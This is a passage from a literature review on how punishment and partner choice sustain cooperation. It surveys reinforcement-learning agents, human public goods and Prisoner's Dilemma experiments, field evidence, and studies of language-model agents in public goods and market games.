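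Dasgupta and Musolesi expected competition for partners to encourage antisocial punishment, but their results give little support to this. Under peer punishment, the early phase of antisocial punishment occurred with and without partner choice. Punishing a cooperator in their model also lowers the punisher's reputation and leaves the victim's unchanged, so an agent can't make a rival look worse by punishing it. The agents' inexperience is a simpler explanation for the early phase.

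### What partner choice adds

In every setting with partner choice, agents learned to choose cooperators almost all the time. Adding partner choice to peer punishment raised cooperation slightly, made it more stable, and gave the highest total reward of any setting. With peer punishment alone, cooperation continued to fluctuate after about episode 750, because agents punished less when cooperation was high, defection then increased, and agents began punishing again.

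Agents also learned to prefer partners who had punished defectors, most strongly under peer punishment. This made punishing more valuable, since agents who were chosen more often played more games. Partner choice slightly delayed cooperation under third-party punishment, alone or combined with peer punishment, perhaps because agents had more to learn at once.

Defection took over when agents could see reputations while deciding whether to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi infer that agents should base punishment on another agent's latest action rather than its past record. Reputations based only on how agents punished worked best in the first 500 episodes, but by the end they led to much less cooperation than reputations that also included how agents played.

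Partner choice therefore improved a system that already worked but could not fix one in which punishing was a net loss. Punishment and partner choice complemented each other in these experiments only once a subsidy had solved the second-order problem.

### Helping agents learn whom to punish

If agents need to practise punishing defectors, extra rules could give them more chances to practise. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), using a game where agents collect berries on a grid. They later developed the work in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

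A berry is worth 4 points, but one of the 24 kinds is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it hard to work out which berry caused the harm. In one version, eating the poisonous kind is taboo, and agents that do so appear to the others in a different colour. A punished agent loses 35 points. The punisher gains a net 15 points if the target broke the taboo and loses 20 if it did not.

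The taboo helped agents avoid the poison, because punishment follows much sooner than the poison's effects. With a second taboo, on a harmless berry, agents learned faster and more reliably to punish offenders and obey the rules, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. The second taboo gave them more offenders to practise punishing, and aiming at an offender takes the same skill whichever rule the offender has broken.

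This is evidence about learning to enforce rules, and only indirectly about cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that the berries are plentiful, so agents face no conflict between their own interests and the group's. An agent that avoids poison benefits itself. Punishers also profit, though in this game the 35 points they gain equal the offender's loss.

In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues added a social dilemma. Sixteen agents eat berries of three colours but also have to plant them, and planting brings the planter no direct reward. Berries ripen fastest when one colour dominates, so agents have to agree on a colour as well as share the work. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green.

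In the first version, agents lost nothing by punishing but earned no reward for it, and they failed to settle on a colour. Removing the punisher's loss was thus not enough to make punishment useful. In the second version, a hidden rule required red berries, and agents gained a net 10 for punishing anyone who had not planted red. One colour then came to make up more than 95% of the berries. However, agents eventually stopped punishing, and several planted nothing or another colour.

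The third version had the same rewards but also displayed the required colour on an "altar" in the middle of the map. Agents who had visited it remembered the colour. They kept punishing free-riders after red had taken over, more of them complied, and total reward was the highest of the three versions. A public rule seems to help agents keep punishing once offenders are rare, a situation in which third-party punishers had trouble in Dasgupta and Musolesi's model.

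Agents can also learn the rule from one another. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent learns to predict what its group will disapprove of and gets an internal reward for punishing as the group does. This internal reward removes the need for an outside one, but it gives agents a motive beyond their own payoff in the game.

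### From five agents to a network

Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated their experiments on partner choice and on punishment that rewards the punisher with up to 30 agents, and found much the same behaviour. They also report that Schmid and colleagues found cooperation under third-party punishment among up to 128 Q-learners, though Tang and colleagues include that work among the studies that reward the punisher directly. Population size should matter little with such rewards, because an agent that gains 2 as soon as it punishes a defector has reason to do so even if the two never meet again.

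The failure of costly punishment is more informative about large populations. With five agents and random matching, a punisher has a one-in-four chance of meeting the same partner again in the next episode, so it has a fair prospect of benefiting if that partner reforms. If learners don't adopt costly punishment under these conditions, they have even less reason to in a large, well-mixed population.

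The result for five agents doesn't show whether costly punishment would emerge on a sparse network, where an agent with four permanent neighbours meets each of them in every round. Such an agent could recover the cost of getting a neighbour to cooperate by punishing it, if the relationship lasts long enough and the agent values future rewards highly enough. The lattice models of Yang and colleagues and of *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* have permanent neighbours, but their agents don't learn whether to punish.

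Five agents are also too few to form the clusters through which cooperation spreads on a lattice. Experiments that small could fail to show the abrupt collapses and dependence on history that appeared among 10,000 agents.

Partner choice would also have to work differently on a large network, where agents are more likely to know only their neighbours. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's model, the neural network an agent uses to choose partners takes in every agent's reputation, which would mean 10,000 numbers in a population the size of the lattice. Defectors in this model also can't reliably identify and avoid punishers as they do in Takesue's, because a single reputation score combines how an agent plays with how it punishes.

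For the same reasons, these experiments can't support Dasgupta and Musolesi's broader claim that partner selection does little in large groups and that punishment is needed instead. Their largest population had 30 agents, and they did not run a version with partner choice but no punishment stage.

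## Experiments with people

Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners never adopted punishment that lowered their own reward, but people will accept a loss to punish others, even strangers they will probably never meet again. Experimenters usually keep participants anonymous and pay them according to how they play, so someone who cared only about the money would have the same reason to defect as a modelled agent.

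### Punishing free-riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. Every student played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it.

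In the rounds with punishment, students saw the others' contributions and could then assign points to any of them. Each point removed 10% of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free-rider earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 for contributing like the others. One point from each of the other three cuts the 44 to 30.8, which is less than the free-rider would have earned by contributing.

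Some students got new group members at random in every round, while others stayed in one group. Even in the fixed groups, the computer shuffled the order in which it listed contributions, so nobody could build a reputation. If all the students had cared only about money and known this about each other, none would have punished or contributed. The table shows their average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

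| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed everything, although punishers could no longer gain from anyone's later cooperation. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and fell as soon as it ended, so the threat alone had an effect. Students who met new people every round contributed less and never settled on a common standard.

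The further a student's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment points the student received. In fixed groups, those who contributed at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 points on average. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free-riders, and they reached the same conclusion after another experiment in 2002. People who are angry can punish without expecting to gain from it later.

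### Punishing cooperators

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and each token a student spent on punishment took three from the target.

Students in every city punished free-riders, and by similar amounts. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished high contributors as heavily as low contributors.

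Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions when punishment was allowed. Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment across cities, and in some cities the option to punish did not increase cooperation. Free-riders in cities with more antisocial punishment also responded less to being punished (the correlation across cities was −0.87). This makes sense if contributing more gives little protection from fines.

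Revenge seems to be one motive for punishing cooperators. Students did it more after being punished themselves in the previous round. They never learned who had punished them, but they had good reason to suspect high contributors. Nobody could abstain from the game, so the closest comparison is the compulsory version of Rand and Nowak's model, in which defectors also punished cooperators.

Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. With only 16 groups of students, it is hard to say which of these differences matters. The amount of antisocial punishment also depends on the game. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) compared two games in Valencia, each with about 60 students in fixed groups of four. In the standard public goods game, antisocial punishment was common and the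 option to punish did little good. In the other game, where everyone's return depended on the lowest contribution in the group, antisocial punishment was rare and the option to punish substantially raised both contributions and earnings.

However, members have much less temptation to defect in the second game. Contributing less than everyone else lowers the return for the whole group, including the low contributor, so a member who expects the others to contribute does best by matching them. Punishment therefore only has to help the group coordinate on a high contribution, whereas in most of the models it has to outweigh a gain from defecting.

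### Whether punishment pays

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, asked whether punishers gain anything in the long run. They had 104 people from the Boston area play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner either 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting took 1 from the partner. In half the sessions, players could instead pay 1 to make the partner lose 4.

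| | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of choices that were punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gains 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| Partner gains 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Punishment raised cooperation but did not significantly change average payoffs. The players who punished most earned least, and in the version where the partner gained 2, the five highest earners never punished. When a partner defected, high earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish, so the difference in earnings was not just due to punishers having met more defectors. Punishment rarely restored cooperation and sometimes started a cycle of retaliation.

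*When Punishment Pays* argues that the design made this result almost inevitable. Players had to choose between punishing and making an ordinary move, whereas in most experiments they can do both. Someone who punished was therefore 2 units worse off that round than if they had defected, because they also gave up the 1 unit that defecting would have earned. A separate punishment option also matters less in a pair, where defecting in return can't hurt bystanders.

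This is a good reason not to apply the finding about individual punishers to groups. But Dreber and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments, most of them with groups, and found that punishment lowered average payoffs in four, made no significant difference in three and raised payoffs in one. Dreber and colleagues accept that longer experiments might give better results, and Fehr and Gächter's figures suggest why. By the last round, fixed groups with punishment contributed 15 tokens more per person than those without, which was worth 9 tokens to each member before any fines. Most of that gain remains once people rarely need to punish.

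Making one punisher stronger than the other doesn't seem to help cooperation in pairs. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, matched strong players with weak ones. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no further benefit, and in some conditions it made them more likely to defect and retaliate.

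### Cheap fines and the spread of cooperation

The cost of punishing also matters. Egas and Riedl ran a public goods game in groups of three. Each member had 20 units, and every unit contributed returned 0.5 to each member, so a free-rider who kept all 20 gained 10 more than by contributing them. The experiment varied the cost g of one unit of punishment and the fine f it imposed. The last column shows how much the other two members had to spend to cancel the free-rider's gain.

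| Cost g | Fine f | Spending needed to cancel a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 |

Contributions were significantly higher with the cheap, strong fine in the first row than in any other version, including one without punishment.

In *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, Bond (2019) reanalysed these data to see whether cooperation spread from person to person. Participants played six rounds and never met the same person twice, so Bond could trace chains of meetings. If A met B in one round and B met C in the next, A might influence C without ever meeting C.

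In every version, an extra unit from one group member predicted 0.11 to 0.16 extra units from another in the following round. When the fine was cheap and strong, effects appeared up to three steps away, with 0.05 extra units at two steps and 0.08 at three. When the fine was expensive and strong, effects reached two steps, and in the other versions they reached only one.

There are reasons to doubt the estimates for these longer chains. If each person only passed on what they had seen, an effect of at most 0.16 per step would shrink to about 0.03 after two steps and 0.004 after three. The estimate for three steps is about 20 times that, and larger than the one for two, so something besides imitation may connect the contributions. The cheap, strong fine also differed significantly from the other versions only at three steps. The network here only records who met whom. Participants had no lasting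 neighbours and could not choose whom they met, and low contributions could spread in the same way as high ones.

### Fixed networks

In the evolutionary models, fixed networks help cooperation because cooperators form clusters. Experiments with people have found little of this benefit. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) summarises experiments on several kinds of fixed network, including very large ones, and reports that none of the networks raised cooperation significantly. Typically, about half the participants cooperated at first, but cooperation then fell to around 20%.

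People respond to their neighbours differently from the modelled agents. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes three experiments on fixed networks in which participants could see their neighbours' payoffs. Cooperators with many defecting neighbours tended to start defecting, but defectors with many cooperating neighbours were no more likely to start cooperating. Under those conditions, clusters of cooperators can shrink but not grow.

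Antonioni and colleagues also cite evidence that people ignore what their neighbours earn. Instead, many show what researchers call moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, they are likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours also cooperated. After defecting, they will probably defect again whatever their neighbours do.

### Networks that people can change

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) compared fixed and changing networks in an online experiment, whose data Jordan and colleagues later reanalysed. Groups had about 20 members, and a fifth of all possible links existed at the start. In each round, participants could either pay 50 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 100, or give nothing to anyone. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

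After each round, the computer picked some pairs in the group, linked or not. It showed one member of each pair what the other had just done and let that member break an existing link or create a new one. Cooperation stayed high when the computer picked 30% of pairs. When it picked 10%, cooperation declined much as it did on a fixed network.

A group of 20 has 190 pairs, so each person made nearly three decisions about links per round at 30%, compared with about one at 10%. Counting each decision as a link update gives a switching share w of about 0.74 at 30% and 0.49 at 10%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.8 that Santos and colleagues' agents needed with 30 links each, because most pairs in this experiment were not linked initially. The games were also short, lasting five rounds on average with an 80% chance of continuing after each round. At 10%, a given link comes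 up for review only once in ten rounds on average, so most people who had a defector as a neighbour would never have had the chance to leave.

The total number of links could change, unlike in Santos and colleagues' model. In the early rounds, participants created many more links than they broke, so cooperators gained new partners as well as getting rid of bad ones. Jordan and colleagues think this is why people in the faster-changing networks would start cooperating even when their neighbours defected. But over all rounds, in those networks too, defectors were more likely to start cooperating if more of their neighbours cooperated.

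The fixed network's failure to sustain cooperation in this experiment is consistent with the b/c > k rule. The benefit was only twice the cost, and people had about four neighbours each, so the rule would not predict cooperation. The experiment shows that changing links can sustain cooperation under these conditions, but not whether a fixed network could do so with a higher benefit or fewer neighbours.

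Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) found that even fairly infrequent chances to change partners raised cooperation. Their participants could see up to five previous moves by each partner, with labels to tell partners apart, according to *Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014). Participants in the experiment by Rand and colleagues saw only the last move. Better information may have made each chance to switch more valuable, so there is probably no single rate at which links have to change to sustain cooperation.

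Which links change also matters. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (Zhu, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and Christakis. Cooperation rose when they gave people extra chances to break links, but fell when they encouraged random cooperators and defectors to connect, hoping to change the defectors. It fell because a new defecting neighbour harmed the cooperator more than the cooperator helped the defector. This result goes against the models by Hanaki and colleagues and by Takesue, in which contact with successful cooperators converts defectors.

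Connecting cooperators with defectors can increase cooperation if the pairs and timing are chosen well. As Zhu recounts, McKee and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning system to recommend links between players based on their past behavior. The system connected cooperators with defectors mostly in the early rounds and separated them later, and cooperation rose.

Zhu used the choices of 1,462 people in an earlier experiment to look for signs of which players might respond well. Defectors who had taken longer to decide were more likely to cooperate in the next round, and cooperators who had taken longer were more likely to defect. Slower cooperators were also more willing to connect to defectors. These are correlations, but they suggest that slow defectors may be easier to convert to cooperation than quick ones.

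### When moving away doesn't help

Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez tested a different way of leaving partners, by letting people move. They placed 20 people on a grid of 64 cells, where they played a Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone in the adjacent cells. In each round, people could switch between cooperating and defecting and then move to an empty cell next to them. Cooperation fell from about 40% to about 20%, the same as on fixed grids.

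Small clusters of cooperators kept forming, but defectors reached their edges, and the cooperators there soon moved away or began to defect. Moving on this grid is much less selective than breaking a link, because it can separate a cooperator from several neighbours at once, including cooperative ones. People also couldn't see who their new neighbours would be before they moved, or stop a defector from following them.

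The payoffs also gave cooperators little reason to move away from defectors. A cooperator earned 0 from a defecting neighbour, the same as from an empty cell, so moving helped only if it brought the cooperator next to another cooperator. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, however, a cooperator lost 50 points for each defecting neighbour.

People may also fail to find good partners if they have to pay to learn how a stranger has behaved. In a 2014 experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, participants each began with four partners and played 15 rounds. In each round, they could break one link, choosing whether to drop a cooperator or a defector, or ask for a link to a random stranger. Both sides had to agree to a new link. Before agreeing, people could check what the other had just done, at a price that varied between groups.

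| Price of checking a stranger | Cooperation in the last round | Share of strangers that cooperators checked | Average number of partners at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | About 80% | 95% | About 6 |
| About half the gain from one round of mutual cooperation | 55% | Just under 80% | About 5 |
| Nearly all of that gain | 35% | About 60% | Under 4 |

Even the higher price was worth paying, since a bad partner could cost more than that and a good one would bring gains for several rounds. But as fewer cooperators checked, defectors found new partners more easily, which weakened the incentive to cooperate. The 55% in the middle row is an average over some groups that ended up with mostly cooperators and others that ended up with mostly defectors.

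People could leave a defector without penalty in all three conditions, so being able to leave was not enough to sustain cooperation. Information about strangers lowered cooperation in the model by Hanaki and colleagues, but people seem much less inclined than the model's agents to copy successful cooperators, so they lose little by avoiding defectors.

### Using both remedies

People can also combine leaving with punishment by moving to a group that punishes free-riders. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose repeatedly between a community whose members could reward and punish one another and one without sanctions. Many were at first reluctant to join the community with sanctions, but over time almost everyone did, and contributions there rose nearly to the maximum. The researchers called the sanctioning institution the "undisputed winner" (quoted in Giberson, *Punish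 or Perish?*).

In this experiment, punishment and partner switching complement each other. When cooperators leave a community without sanctions, the free-riders there lose the contributions they depend on. The free-riders then have a reason to follow, but they face punishment if they do. Unlike Hauert and colleagues' abstainers, these participants could leave for a better version of the public good.

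However, *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* describes an experiment in which participants who could move between groups with different systems all rejected standard peer punishment. They preferred either peer punishment in groups that could first agree on how much members should contribute, or punishment by an elected judge. Groups that could agree on a norm needed little punishment. When the experimenters removed the chance to agree, the elected judge became the dominant system. This suggests that some of the losses from peer punishment in other experiments come from disagreement about what deserves it.

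An experiment called the Mutual Aid game also tested Sigmund and colleagues' predictions about paying for punishment in advance. As predicted, punishment pools emerged only if they also fined second-order free-riders. However, peer punishment was more stable than expected.

Dewey, Ando and colleagues (2024), in *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games*, added punishment to a changing network much like the one Rand and colleagues used. In the first of two experiments, 719 people played 15 rounds in groups of about 15, and after each round the computer picked 30% of pairs to review their links. Besides cooperating or defecting, players could spend 50 points per neighbour to take 100 points from each.

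Players chose to punish in only 562 of 9,776 decisions, or about 6%. Punishing cost a player with the average of 5.9 neighbours 295 points, while breaking a link was free. Punishment also hit every neighbour, including the cooperators. A player surrounded by defectors might still want to punish, and in 307 cases fewer than half of the punisher's neighbours had just cooperated. But in 286 cases, some of which were also among the 307, the punisher was poorer than their neighbours were on average and may have wanted to close the gap. In 149 cases, a neighbour had punished in the previous round, which suggests retaliation or copying.

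Players took 7.0 seconds on average to decide to punish, compared with 5.3 to cooperate and 5.8 to defect. In a second experiment, players under time pressure punished about as often as in the first. Because every game included punishment, the experiments can't show whether it raised cooperation beyond what changing links achieved. They also don't test punishment aimed only at defectors, the kind used in Takesue's model.

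### What people care about

Letting people change partners might sustain cooperation even if everyone is selfish, because cooperating helps them attract good partners. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, tested whether this incentive is enough. About four weeks before the experiment, they used a questionnaire to sort people into prosocials, who care about what others get, and egoists, who care mostly about their own payoff. They then placed 360 of these people in groups of 12 that were all prosocial, all egoist or half of each.

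Everyone started with three partners and played 12 rounds on a fixed network and 12 on a changing one. On the changing network, participants could drop a partner after each round and get a random new one they knew nothing about. They could also cooperate with one partner while defecting against another.

In groups made up only of prosocials, being able to change partners multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.7. In groups made up only of egoists, it multiplied them by about 1.9. Only the effect on prosocials was statistically significant, and Melamed and colleagues conclude that changing networks promote cooperation only among prosocials. This conclusion is too strong, because the estimate for egoists is also positive and a difference in significance does not show that the effects differ.

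The evidence is clearer that prosocials benefited more. Their relationships lasted almost one round longer than those of egoists because prosocials cooperated more. In mixed groups, prosocials had gained about half a partner on average by the end, while egoists had lost about a third of one. Prosocials also earned significantly more on changing networks than on fixed ones, but egoists did not.

Even groups of only prosocials cooperated much less on fixed networks. They could not be sure their partners meant well, so one wary defection often led to another. Such cycles of retaliation were 75% less likely when people could change partners. Changing partners therefore helps well-meaning people avoid feuds as well as escape exploiters.

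These participants followed Out-for-Tat only loosely, dropping 41% of partners who had defected and 15% of those who had cooperated. Cooperation still rose, even though new partners were complete strangers. In the 2014 experiment by Antonioni and colleagues, by contrast, costly information harmed cooperation. Participants there had to treat all their partners alike, whereas here they could be cautious with a newcomer without hurting their other partners, which probably made information about strangers less important.

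*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* found that people who free-ride when nobody can punish them punished low contributors about as much as conditional cooperators did. Most evolutionary models instead assume that punishers are cooperators and that free-riders leave punishing to others. The free-riders in the experiment somewhat resemble the hypocrites in Helbing and colleagues' model, who defect but fine other defectors, except that they contributed more once they could be punished themselves.

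People also give up money to resist an unfair partner when they have no separate way to punish. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with co-players who either demanded an excessive share of the gains or were generous. The extortioners earned more than each person they played, but less than the generous co-players did. Participants refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, which reduced their own earnings and the extortioners' even more. A Q-learner with no concern for fairness would not have this reason to withhold cooperation.

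People's willingness to punish also depends on how much it costs and on what they learn from others. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) followed successive generations of participants who received advice about how to play. They punished often when it cost almost nothing. In one series where punishing cost 1 cent, punishment disappeared by the fourth generation but later returned, and about five people per generation chose it from then on. Advice can therefore sustain costly punishment, or bring it back, even when punishers don't earn more than others.

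### Outside the laboratory

In everyday life, people often deal with free-riders by avoiding them. Fehr and Gächter cite the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate strike-breakers, and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. These measures are closer to the exclusion in Nakamaru and Yokoyama's model than to a fine.

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that laboratory experiments give a misleading picture of costly punishment. People clearly punish when an experimenter gives them the means, but there is little evidence that individuals in real communities punish free-riders at a loss to themselves, especially as uninvolved third parties. Defenders of the experiments reply that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so punishment would be hard to observe even if it were essential. Guala's side answers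 that this makes the theory too easy to defend, because both the presence and the absence of punishment would count in its favour.

The reply is plausible, since contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment changed as soon as the threat appeared or disappeared. But observers in the field usually can't remove the threat to see what happens, as experimenters can. Other behaviour in these games does carry over to real life. Shrimp fishers in Brazil who contributed more in a public goods game also cut larger holes in their buckets to let young shrimp escape, which preserves the shared stock. In Ethiopia, groups of herders with more conditional cooperators planted more trees in the forests they managed. However, these results concern contributing and provide little evidence about who pays to punish.

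Anthropologists have found that people in societies without a central government usually punish free-riders jointly. Among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, the community discusses whether a man was a coward in battle, and if it decides he was, men of his own age group beat him. The Warlpiri of Australia appoint someone to carry out a punishment and others to protect that person from revenge. Punishers in these societies still take risks, but they have the group's approval. They also don't face retaliation alone, whereas the punishers in Dreber and colleagues' experiment did.

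## Experiments with language-model agents

Experimenters have a language model play a game by describing the rules in a prompt, asking for a move, and adding the result to the next prompt. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change during the game, so the agents can adapt only by reading the record of earlier rounds, and they keep nothing after the game. This way of adapting is much more limited than reinforcement learning, but a language model starts with far more knowledge than a Q-learner, including descriptions of some of the experiments in the previous section. Language-model agents also do not necessarily pursue their own payoff. Some experimenters instruct them to maximise their earnings, while others leave the aim open.

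Small models seem to adapt very little within a game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the Qwen 2.5 family, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the ten-round public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues used. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. When the prompt stated what the others would contribute, the largest model gave roughly half a token more for each extra token from them. But when the prompt announced the final round, it almost always contributed its usual amount. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game and settle on a level of cooperation they associate with it. Larger models may adapt more. Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models switched to defection in the last round.

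If agents do not revise their behaviour during a game, neither a fine nor the loss of a partner can teach them to cooperate.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) adapted the experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, with no goal set in the prompt. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions could then pay 1 token to give another member 1, or pay 1 to make another member lose 3.

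The study compared four conventional models with several reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
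| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the free-riding to the reasoning itself. Each agent had to justify its decisions, and o1-mini's justification was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group without sanctions. Agents from the cooperative models more often mentioned the benefit to the group. These justifications are suggestive, but a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice. The pattern also has an exception, since o3-mini at medium effort had no free-riders. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single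 run each, and all these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

The experiment doesn't show that sanctions produced the cooperation. Every agent could join the group with sanctions, so there was no comparison population without that option. The most cooperative models also hardly ever punished. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished.

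Where agents did punish, they could lose more than they gained from cooperating, because each punishment destroys 4 tokens. o3-mini contributed more at high effort than at low effort but earned less, 37 tokens per round compared with 44. It would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished.

### Punishment that lowers contributions

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared groups of model agents with published human results. The benchmark, SILICA, used twelve publicly downloadable models with at most 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and DeepSeek families. In its public goods game, four agents each received 20 points per round for ten rounds, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each member. In one version, agents could then spend points on punishment, and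 each point spent took 3 from the target.

The option to punish raises contributions in human groups, but here it significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents understand that they can punish, but respond to punishment in the opposite way to people.

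Agents typically spent 2.5 points each per round on punishment and lost another 7.5 to punishment by others. The average agent therefore lost 10 points, nearly as much as the 12 points per member that a group gains when everyone contributes everything instead of nothing.

The results differ from those with people partly because these models had less free-riding to correct. Without punishment, people's contributions fall to about 15% of the endowment by the last round. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-8B ended above 95%, so punishment could lower their contributions but hardly raise them. The link between punishing and falling contributions also comes from comparing whole models rather than individual agents, so it doesn't establish that an agent contributes less after a fine. A model that treats the game as hostile might both punish more and contribute less.

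Teo also added a punishment stage and found that final-round contributions were lower with it at all six sizes of Qwen 2.5, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens out of 20. In human groups, punishment raises them by about 12 tokens. Agents who contributed more received more punishment at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but less at 32 billion.

Revenge does not explain the agents' antisocial punishment, although it partly explains such punishment among people. Agents that had received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. Two of the three models already showed the pattern in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Teo suggests that these models single out the most conspicuous contributor. But the 7-billion-parameter model did the reverse in the first round, and the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt, so Teo says the result needs replication. The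 software also counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the cost of the sanctions, because calling them "deductions", "fees" or "points" made no consistent difference. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agents don't adapt. If agents never responded to events, fines would neither raise nor lower their cooperation. The mere presence of a punishment stage might change how the models play, and comparing agents before and after they received fines would help test this.

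Many of these language models punish from the start but gain nothing from it, whereas the Q-learners of Dasgupta and Musolesi did not learn to punish when punishing lowered their own reward.

### Fines in a marketplace

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared peer punishment with central fines and several other mechanisms. They simulated a market of 18 agents run by DeepSeek-V3, each with seven to nine trading partners. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen told the agents in the prompt that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own utility. Agents could always talk to one another.

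The market ran for 200 rounds. From round 51, Ng and Shen added scripted traders that always cheated, bringing their number to 16 in the last 50 rounds. The table gives the average utility of the original agents.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no scripted cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 scripted cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Changeable links with reputation scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
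| Central fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores alone | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Central punishment helped a little. An automatic regulator warned agents that cheated too often, then fined them, and finally suspended them for three rounds. Agents ended with 7% more utility than with communication alone, and the regulator produced the most equal distribution.

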